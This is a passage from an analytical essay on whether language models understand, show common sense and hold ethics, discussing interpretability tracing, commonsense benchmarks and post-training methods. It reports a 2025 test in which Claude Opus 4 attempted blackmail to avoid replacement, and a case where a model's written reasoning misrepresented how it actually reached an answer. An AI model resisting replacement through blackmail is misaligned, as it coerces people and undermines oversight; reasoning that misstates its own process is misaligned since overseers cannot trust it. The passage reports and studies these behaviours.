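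These points are reasons not to criticize models hastily, but they could also make a claim of understanding hard to refute, since a defender can always suggest that a sound mechanism was present but inactive. The taxi research avoided this problem because Beckmann and his colleagues found the map and showed that the model used it. Without such evidence, a failure should still lower confidence in a model on similar questions, whatever the cause.

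### Whether sorting answers requires a concept of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann use these findings to argue against three camps. "Anthropomorphisers" freely say that models understand things. "Deflationists" would describe models only in mathematical or statistical terms, such as matrix multiplication or pattern matching. "Indifferentists" don't care how a model works as long as its output is useful. The labels are rough, since Queloz and Beckmann count Mandelkern and Linzen as anthropomorphisers, although those two argued only that models' words may refer to things.

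The main argument concerns a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. A mathematical description of the model doesn't help, because it fits a brilliant diagnosis and an absurd one equally well. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark isn't enough either, since the model may have used shortcuts that fail on this patient. The doctor could check the model's record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which she doesn't yet know.

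She therefore has to ask about the process that produced the diagnosis: whether the diagnosis depends on the causes of the disease, whether it would stay the same if irrelevant details of the case changed, and whether it fits with what the model says about treatment. Philosophers have used each of these questions to define understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a deflationist who separates good pattern matching from bad has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

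The deflationist's best answer is to accept the distinction between sound procedures and shortcuts, but not to call the use of sound procedures "understanding". An engineer can tell a calculator that carries digits correctly from one with a faulty circuit, and rely on the first, without thinking that either understands arithmetic. She needs only the idea of a mechanism that works over a known range. "Understanding" normally implies more. If we say a child understands addition, we expect her to be able to explain how she got an answer and to notice when she has made a mistake. Queloz and Beckmann give up the expectation that these abilities go together, because models violate it. A deflationist can fairly say that what remains is a new concept, and that the old word will mislead people, since a user who hears that Haiku understands addition will probably believe its story about carrying the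 1.

The argument against track records also applies partly to mechanisms. A circuit that researchers found in earlier cases is useful to the doctor only if the model also uses it in the new case. Unless someone traces the model's computation in the new case, she must again judge whether that case is similar to the earlier ones.

So the argument rules out a blanket dismissal of models, but it doesn't show that anyone must describe them as understanding. The film-review classifier and the clock network both learned regularities from examples, but the classifier fails when an actor's name changes, while the clock network works on sums that weren't in its training examples. Critics may be right that a model has only learned correlations, but users can't tell from this which answers to trust.

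### What tracing can tell a user about one answer

In a case similar to the doctor's, Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph linked the symptoms to this answer through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct problems that it had also represented.

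This is good evidence that the suggestion depended on a relevant diagnosis and not only on words that often appear together. It doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct, since a model that had learned a false medical fact could reach a wrong answer through equally orderly steps. It is also weak evidence of how the model would handle other patients. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was comparing possible diagnoses. They warn against trusting a model's medical answers on this basis without a human expert.

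Most users can't do this tracing, because it requires access to the model's weights and a trained imitation of the model, which companies rarely provide for their commercial models. Anyone can trace some small open models on the website Neuronpedia, where users had made over 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint project's report. Even when the method works, a trained researcher needs an hour or two to get the overall picture from a graph, and each graph explains only one token of an answer that may contain hundreds. If a graph shows no shortcut, the model may still have used one that the features don't capture.

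The model's own account of its reasoning is not a dependable guide to how it reached an answer. In one experiment, a user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have got 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had obtained 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote down matched the graph.

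Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the difference by changing the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning changed to reach whatever number the user gave, but in the square root problem, the model reached the correct answer every time. Users can run this kind of test without access to the model's internals by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the answer changes.

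## What test results show about common sense

Some tests change an irrelevant detail to find out what an answer depends on, but tests of common sense more often leave out a relevant one. Suppose a friend has bought a sofa and asks whether to walk or drive to the shop to collect it. The question doesn't mention weight, but the answer depends on the fact that one person can't carry a sofa home. Common sense, as researchers test it, is unstated everyday knowledge that a person or a model applies when it is relevant. A model could therefore lack common sense because it doesn't know that sofas are heavy, or because it knows this and still recommends walking.

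### Scores and the abilities behind them

A test measures performance, which is what a system does on one occasion. People who cite a score usually want to draw a conclusion about competence, the underlying ability. Chomsky drew this distinction for language in the 1960s. A tired speaker, for example, may garble a sentence without having forgotten the grammar. A model's score may understate its competence because the format of the questions causes errors, or overstate it because the model used a shortcut or because test questions or their answers were in its training data (contamination).

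The Winograd schemas, once the standard test of common sense, suffered from both shortcuts and contamination. The computer scientist Terry Winograd published the first example in 1972, and Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a whole test of this kind in 2012. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too *big*.
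- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too *small*.

"It" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar doesn't settle this, but anyone who knows that a container must be larger than its contents gets both right. The sentences were paired to guard against shortcuts. A program that always chooses "trophy" gets only one of the two right, so it scores 50%.

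The best program in a 2016 competition answered 58% of the questions correctly. Four years later, GPT-3 reached about 88% without task-specific training. By then, researchers had found that word associations alone could solve some of the questions. In one, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired in one version and removed in the other. People write about repairing roofs and removing trees more often than the reverse, so a program can work out what "it" refers to in both versions by counting how often the words appear together.

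OpenAI also found that 132 of the 273 schemas in the usual collection were in GPT-3's training data, although in a different format. GPT-3 scored only slightly lower on the schemas that OpenAI's check classed as clean, so contamination probably explains little of its score. But only someone with access to the training data could have checked this.

Later test designers have tried keeping their questions private or inventing situations that nobody has written about. Some also select questions that existing models get wrong, which keeps a test difficult but makes its scores a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

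### Current scores on everyday questions

SimpleBench is a successor in spirit to the Winograd schemas. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 multiple-choice questions, each with six options, about space, time, social situations and trick wording. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model released in 2024, scored 41.7% according to an early version of the SimpleBench website, and Gemini 3 Pro later scored 76.4%.

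The best models now score higher than people on SimpleBench. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and people at 83.7%.

The human figure is rough because it comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Its margin of error is about five percentage points, so a three-point lead is too small to show that the models are better. The standard prompt also tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer", which hints that an obvious calculation may be a trap. People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely add such a hint. Still, models once scored half as well as people on this test and now score about the same.

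A high average can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy prompts, grouped in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when models had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants to get credit for a family. The highest score under this rule was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

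Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so their results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Only 16 of the prompts are categorized as commonsense and physical reasoning, and visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, which tests careful looking rather than everyday knowledge.

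The same doubt applies to *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests whether models can infer what an image implies but does not show. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether two more books would fit on a library shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. The models probably know that books fit into gaps but misjudged these ones. Researchers could check this by describing the shelf in words.

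### From under 1% to 99.9% on unfamiliar games

Sceptics can reply that a model scores well on SimpleBench because it has already read similar questions. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of that suspicion. It has 135 turn-based games, designed by hand, that come without instructions, so the player has to try the controls, work out the rules and guess the goal.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and examines 160 recorded attempts to find out why they scored so low.

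The two models often noticed what a button did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth move that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never concluded that it should aim the container before pouring. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 had a false theory of what a click did but still finished the first level in 37 actions because the level happened to be forgiving. It kept the theory for the second level and got stuck.

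A system that could only adapt what it had already read would behave this way, and as recently as spring 2026 this was good evidence for the sceptics. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with an adapter designed for OpenAI's models. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles.

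Under the standard conditions, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. At a low reasoning setting, the model scored 17.5% without the adapter and 98.0% with it. This is a clear case of performance differing from competence, since the first score alone would seriously understate what the model could do.

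GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising the games, because ARC Prize keeps the scored set semi-private. Its notes also record where objects are, how they interact and which actions should come next, in a shorthand it invented while playing. This is direct evidence against the view that models do well only on tasks similar to examples they have seen.

The ARC Prize test is much weaker evidence of common sense. ARC Prize deliberately left out the cultural knowledge that people and models normally rely on, so the games test how well a player learns new rules rather than whether it applies facts it already knows. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize accepts that the test does not represent the complexity of the real world.

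### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis refutes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

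The proof shows that a language model can produce mathematics that goes well beyond what people have already written. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for 167 years, so there was none in the training data to copy or lightly rearrange. Critics who say that models only recombine text usually mean that the output stays close to its sources, and so can contain a true statement only if they did. The proof refutes that claim for mathematics. It does recombine text in the weaker sense of putting familiar symbols in a new order, but so does every proof by a human mathematician, so recombination in that sense doesn't show that there is anything a model can't do.

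Bender's view that readers supply the coherence of a chatbot's output doesn't apply here either, because Lean's checker adds no coherence of its own. It rejects a proof with one invalid step, however convincing the rest looks, and a process that joined phrases haphazardly would not produce 17 million lines that pass.

Alpöge's part in the work limits what the proof shows about Claude on its own. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude might not have chosen the same route without him. His guidance doesn't support the claim about recombination, because he had no finished proof to give Claude. The proof also doesn't settle whether Claude understands prime numbers by the standard of people who think understanding requires conscious experience or a speaker's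 intentions.

The proof doesn't show whether a model will notice the one ordinary fact that matters to a practical question. A formal proof must state all its assumptions, and the checker reports an error if one is missing. A mathematician or a model can also discard failed attempts, because one success is enough. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive doesn't list the assumptions, gets no error message when the advice is bad, and usually asks once. This is why Kelly and colleagues cite the proof beside their own results. They distinguish a model's ceiling, the hardest thing it can do at least once, from its floor, the easy things it does every time.

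### The car wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon posted four chatbots' answers to the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The question became the best-known example of how poorly chatbots can perform on simple problems.

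The company Opper, which sells access to many models through one service, tested models on the question more systematically. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 of 53 models said "walk" on a single attempt. When the company asked each model ten more times, only five gave the correct answer, "drive", every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

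Each model also had to give a reason. For most of the wrong answers, the reason given was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Some models gave poor reasons for the right answer. Sonar and Sonar Pro, from the search company Perplexity, recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. In the ten further runs, Sonar gave the same argument but recommended walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose walking, although it also wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway".

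When the survey company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, 71.5% gave the right answer, "drive". Wunderlich had expected nearly everyone to get it right. By Wunderlich's count, the people did better than 48 of the 53 models, though GPT-5 was about level with them, with seven right answers out of ten. The people had two buttons and little reason to think hard, so the figure reflects how carefully they read the question as well as what they know. It would be a mistake to infer that more than a quarter of them don't know how a car wash works, and models' wrong answers call for the same caution.

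The question can no longer serve as a test by itself, because it spread so widely that newer models may have trained on it. A model could learn to answer "drive" without learning anything about cars. Even a model that never saw the question could give the right answer for different reasons. It might have worked out that the car must be there, or it might tend to choose driving whenever that is an option.

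### Removing the hidden fact

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations by asking each question in two versions. In the "active" version, an unstated fact rules out the tempting option. In the "removed" version, a small edit makes that fact irrelevant. For example, if you are going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, you should walk. In another pair, the edit changes a couch into a lamp, which you can carry home.

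Call the option that respects the hidden fact C. For the car wash, C is driving. A model's selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often the model chooses C in the active version, when C is right, and p_R is how often it chooses C in the removed version, when C is wrong. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always recommends driving gets every active question right, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0.

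For GPT-5.4,

S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61

GPT-5.4 would score 92% on an ordinary benchmark, which includes only active questions, and would look almost flawless. But in the paired test, it still acted as though the obstacle were there in 31% of the trials where the obstacle was gone.

The benchmark, CORE-100, contains 100 such pairs. Five people judged each version independently, and a pair qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the better action in each version. Ten models answered every question seven times, choosing between two options. The human raters chose C in 96.5% of the active cases and 9.8% of the removed ones. The difference between these rates, called selectivity, was 0.867. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, at 0.876. Claude Opus 4.6 chose C in every active case but also in 18% of the removed ones, and came fourth.

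The human figure of 0.867 is somewhat too high, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. The models' scores are also uncertain. The 95% intervals of the four best models all include the human figure, so the test doesn't establish that these models are less selective than people. But all ten models applied the hidden fact where it was irrelevant more often than they missed it where it mattered, so a benchmark made only of active questions would overstate their ability.

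The typical error was excessive caution, almost the reverse of what the car wash story suggests. The car wash error still occurs mainly with what Li and colleagues call presence constraints, where some object has to be at the destination. On these, the models' answers were correct in 73% of active cases, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of hidden fact. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, on average only 46% of a model's answers were "drive".

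Paired questions also show that some instructions meant to improve a model's common sense do not. On an earlier benchmark with less closely matched questions, telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions its goal required raised the share of prompts it got right every time by nine percentage points. On CORE-100, the same instruction left its active accuracy unchanged and made it apply irrelevant facts more often, so its selectivity fell by 0.04. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was unavailable cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

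Automatic grading can fail in the same way. When Li and colleagues told a grading model about the hidden fact, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the removed questions as wrong. The same grader made no mistakes when it used a neutral rubric.

### What happens as the distance grows

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues examined how the hidden fact affects the choice. They took seven openly released models and varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance, they read off the probabilities the model gave to its two possible answers:

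s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative score favours driving. They also computed this score for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

If a model treats the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash should be negative at every distance, and Li and colleagues expected the curve to be flat. If it treats the requirement as only one consideration among others, the car wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee curve but lie lower:

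s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

where δ is a roughly constant negative number. They found the second pattern in all seven models. Four of them illustrate it:

| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee shop, first distance that favours driving | Car wash, first distance that favours driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
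| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

With natural logarithms, a score of 4.9 means that Qwen3-32B gives walking about 134 times the probability of driving. The purpose of the trip has some effect, since the score would be 8.4 if the trip were for coffee. But it doesn't outweigh the short distance until the car wash is two kilometres away.

GPT-OSS-120B gives the right answer at every distance, apparently because it has little preference for walking in the first place. A sloping curve may not prove bad reasoning, since a sensible model might also grow more confident about driving as the distance increases. But the results for a tyre shop support Li and colleagues' reading, because the hidden requirement lowers the score less there and the same model prefers walking at 10 metres. In Wunderlich's test, which used different wording and required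 a reason, the model said "drive" only once in ten attempts.

These models are fairly small, and the method measures their preference before they write any reasoning. A model that can reason at length may override its initial preference. The curves also describe only how the answers change with the question, and Li and colleagues make no claim about the computation inside the models.

### SaliTrap and impossible requests

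*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a harsher test in which models must respond to requests for help with plans that cannot work. Each of its 1,145 items surrounds an impossible request with numbers that invite a calculation. In some, a person wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, light a lighter 50 metres under water, or buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. In another type, someone offers a photograph of banknotes as payment. A model passes if it identifies the problem and doesn't produce a plan that ignores it.

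The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap on 54.8% of the items, and eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues say they designed the test to expose weaknesses, so the figures don't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. During construction, a strong model tried each candidate item. Wu and colleagues kept the natural-sounding items that it failed and had the others rewritten to hide the problem better.

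In some wrong answers, which Wu and colleagues call hard fails, the model does the whole calculation without objecting. In others, it identifies the problem but complies anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the items, more often than it avoided the trap (27.1%).

Wu and colleagues then retested four models on the items where they had noticed the problem but complied anyway. In one condition they told the model what the trap was, and in another they removed the original task and asked only about the underlying fact. Each change corrected over 90% of these failures in every model. A gentler hint, to consider whether the plan was feasible, worked as well for GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2 but not for the other two. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but that the framing of the task suppresses it.

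The re-test supports this conclusion for only some of the failures. It covered 13% to 44% of the items, depending on the model. By definition, the model had already mentioned the problem in those cases, so it would be surprising if it had turned out to lack the knowledge. The re-test excluded hard fails, which made up 29% to 60% of these four models' responses. Telling a model about the trap also gives it the fact it is supposed to know, so asking the question without the task provides better evidence.

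SaliTrap also has the weakness that Li and colleagues found in other benchmarks. Every request in it is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues report that telling the model to check feasibility first raised the scores of both models they tried it on. Without matching requests that are possible, nobody can tell whether the models got better at spotting impossible requests or just objected more often to any request.

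The four models that took both tests make this more than a theoretical worry:

| Model | Chose C when it was right (p_A) | Chose C when it was wrong (p_R) | Selectivity | Traps avoided in SaliTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 41.2% |

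The most selective model did worst on SaliTrap, and the two that most often identified obstacles that did not exist did best. Four models are too few to establish a pattern. The tests also differ, since CORE-100 offers two options, one of them sensible, while SaliTrap requires a model to refuse the user's request. DeepSeek V4 Pro may recognise a bad plan but avoid contradicting the user. Either way, "common sense" is not a single ability that one score could measure.

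### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

For questions in text, most of the evidence suggests that models have knowledge they don't use. Many of the models in Wunderlich's test answered the same question correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, and the correct answers often came with the right reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained in some runs that the car must be at the car wash and in others that the walk would take less than a minute. A model that didn't know the car had to be there could have given the correct explanation only by luck.

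Li and colleagues' earlier benchmark made a more controlled comparison by varying the misleading detail in 19 scenarios from strong to medium to weak. In one, the car wash was 50 metres away, a ten-minute walk away or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% and then 84.3% as the detail became weaker. All three versions require the same everyday knowledge, so ignorance can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that models often give the short distance more weight than the need to bring the car, much as a crude mechanism inside a model can outweigh a sound one.

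Wunderlich goes too far in concluding that the right answer is "not accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of those models, mentioned the decisive consideration but rejected it. Asking a question ten times in the same wording can show that a model is unreliable on that wording, but not that it lacks the knowledge.

This conclusion is less secure for SaliTrap's hard fails, the items on which a model raised no objection. Researchers could ask each model about the fact behind each of these items. If it usually knew such facts, for example that a slotted spoon can't hold water, these would also be failures to apply what it knew. With images, the fault may lie in perception, which is separate from knowing a fact or applying it.

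Evidence that the models have the relevant knowledge only partly answers the critics, since common sense includes using that knowledge. Adding facts to the training data or running a web search would do little for a model that already contains the fact it needs, such as where a car has to be. Stating the hidden fact in the question helped most with the models that tended to miss it. It raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than an irrelevant clause of the same length did. But to state that fact, a user must first work out that it matters, which is the part of the reasoning the model got wrong.

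## Whether a model can have ethics or only report them

A model can know that a car has to be at the car wash and still recommend walking. The same gap can open in ethics. A chatbot may explain perfectly well why nobody should mislead the police and then, while filling in forms on the web, send them a false tip. Critics who say that language models have no ethics could mean any of four things:

1. The model doesn't know what people judge to be right and wrong.
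2. It doesn't judge new cases consistently, so its verdicts change with details that have no moral importance.
3. It doesn't act on its judgements.
4. It isn't the kind of being that anyone can hold responsible.

Evidence about one of the charges is often little help in assessing the others. An anthropologist can know a community's rules in detail without following them, a judge can rule consistently and still cheat on her taxes, and a small child can act kindly long before anyone holds her responsible for much.

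### Why a common norm may still be wrong

Pretraining rewards a model for matching frequencies. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) write in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to replicate the usage patterns that recur most in their training data. If a collection of old texts contains 1,000 verdicts on whether a husband may open his wife's letters, 700 of them approving, the loss is lowest when the model gives approval a probability of 0.7. A collection from another century would produce a different number, although the act is the same. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that facts about what people do or approve of don't by themselves entail anything about what they ought to do.

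For ordinary facts, such as the location of Paris, how often a claim appears in text is at least evidence that it is true. Philosophers disagree about whether anything similar holds in ethics. Moral realists think moral claims can be true regardless of anyone's opinion, so they can say that people condemn torture partly because they have noticed what is wrong with it. Even then, frequency is poor evidence when the writers profited from the practice they were judging, as slaveholders did. Philosophers who reject realism don't think a larger sample of opinions gets closer to a moral truth, but most of them still think a norm should survive criticism, and popularity doesn't guarantee that it will.

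Humans also learn norms from other people's approval, and their sources aren't necessarily better. A child in a slaveholding family usually absorbed the family's views. When human moral learning escapes the objection, it does so because people revise their rules after noticing that two of them conflict or meeting someone whom a rule harms. Developmental psychologists have found that even young children don't treat every rule as a matter of what adults allow. They tend to say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher permitted it, but that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

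Text records much of how people have revised their moral views, including the arguments of both abolitionists and slaveholders. A model has never been hit, and whether it needs that experience to understand why hitting is wrong depends on disputed theories of understanding. But it can learn arguments, and researchers can test whether its moral judgments change in response to them.

### How developers train norms into a model

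A pretrained model can continue a sermon or a racist pamphlet. Its training text may also give it bad examples to follow. In 2025 tests, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company that was about to replace it. According to The Jerusalem Post, the model attempted blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company later traced this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation, and that it regards the problem as fixed in newer models.

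Post-training selects among the kinds of conduct that pretraining has made possible. One method uses ratings. People compare two answers to a prompt, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r so that the difference in scores predicts people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If this training works perfectly,

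new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that advises a woman to look after her elderly father at home, and 40% prefer one that recommends a care home. The difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would now recommend home care 98% of the time, although two raters in five disagreed.

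OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors to rate outputs for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and gave them written instructions on what to prefer.

A second method replaces many of the ratings with written principles. In "constitutional AI", which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using a principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model also compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human ratings. Anthropic's first list of principles drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

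Developers can also train on examples that include reasons. In "deliberative alignment", a method OpenAI described in 2024, a model receives a request and the company's safety policies, then writes out how the policies apply. Another model grades the results. Developers then train on the best ones with the policies removed from the prompt, so that the model has to recall the policies. Reasons help because an example without them fits many rules. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock might teach a model to avoid helping burglars, or to avoid the subject of locks.

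Different people's norms enter at each step:

| Step | Whose norms enter |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The authors of the text, and the staff who decide what to filter out |
| Ratings | The raters, and the company that selects and instructs them |
| Written principles | The people who write or choose the principles, and the model that interprets them |
| Examples with reasons | The staff who write the policies and select the cases, and the model that writes and grades the reasoning |

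The company has the most influence in every row after the first. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes researchers who build the training datasets and try to work out the ideal "assistant" persona for Claude. The public has little part in this beyond having written the pretraining text without knowing it would be used for training.

### Delphi and the prediction of moral verdicts

Delphi was the clearest early attempt to teach a model morality directly. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) started with a language model of about 11 billion weights that other researchers had already trained to answer common-sense questions. They then trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by crowdworkers. Delphi correctly judged 92.8% of situations it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, which had no such training.

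Small changes in a situation could also change Delphi's judgments. The model labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labeled throwing a ball acceptable, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meatball rude. A table of word pairs could not easily produce the bear judgments, since "child" appears in both an acceptable case and a wrong one.

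An answer counts as right here if it matches the crowdworkers' judgements, so a model that perfectly predicted a prejudiced crowd would score 100%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling Delphi's judgements descriptive, and they place the system within the philosophy of John Rawls. Rawls thought ethics sometimes had to revise a theory to fit people's considered judgements and sometimes had to reject popular judgements that conflict with justice, but Delphi learned only from the judgements. In the journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Jiang and colleagues specify that these came from participants in the United States and acknowledge that the system has limited cultural awareness.

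*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that many of the judgements are not moral ones. Delphi's judgement that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy is medical advice, and its judgement that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee is a religious rule. The paper also finds no clear answer to what would make a sample of situations representative of moral life. Without one, a high score on held-out items from the same collection is little evidence of how well a model would judge other kinds of situations.

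Delphi's public demonstration received more than four million queries, and users soon found that adding a cheerful qualification could reverse a verdict. For example, Delphi approved of genocide when they added that it would make everybody happy. Crowdworkers had probably never judged such a sentence, because nobody talks that way, whereas people approve of many acts described as making everybody happy. Delphi is good evidence that a model can learn what people judge right in familiar cases, but that this knowledge doesn't always determine its verdicts in strange ones.

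### Good advice and unstable judgements

Current chatbots give much longer answers than Delphi did, and people like them. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times* written by a professional philosopher. The result is impressive as a test of prose and tact. But models are also trained on human ratings to give answers people approve of, so the participants may have been repeating the raters' verdict. A single answer also can't show whether the model would have advised the opposite in reply to a differently worded letter.

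Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would lead to a better outcome overall, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, usually recommending whichever option involved doing nothing.

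A preference for inaction can be defended, since many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but the other bias that Cheung and colleagues found can't be. They varied the wording in a second study, with 490 people, so that the same physical act was sometimes the "yes" answer and sometimes the "no" answer. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no". Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time to "Should I report my colleague?" and 40% of the time to "Should I refrain from reporting my colleague?" The two figures would add up to 100% if the model were consistent, but they add up to 70%, so in at least 30% of cases it would advise against both reporting and not reporting.

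A third study used everyday problems from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", such as whether to help a roommate. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the models again showed both biases and the human participants did not. Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without chatbot training and concluded that the biases probably come from that training. If so, they could have arisen without anyone at the company choosing them. Raters who like cautious answers could train a model to answer "no" more often, even if nobody believes "no" is the better moral answer. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may have weaker or different biases.

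Other inconsistencies come from the test itself. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked four models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Like people, the models mostly preferred humans to pets and larger groups to smaller ones, but their preferences tended to be more uncompromising. Ratings can turn a modest majority into a near-certainty, which could explain the difference. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral choices. Choices that depend on such labels are weak evidence that a model has a moral view. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld".

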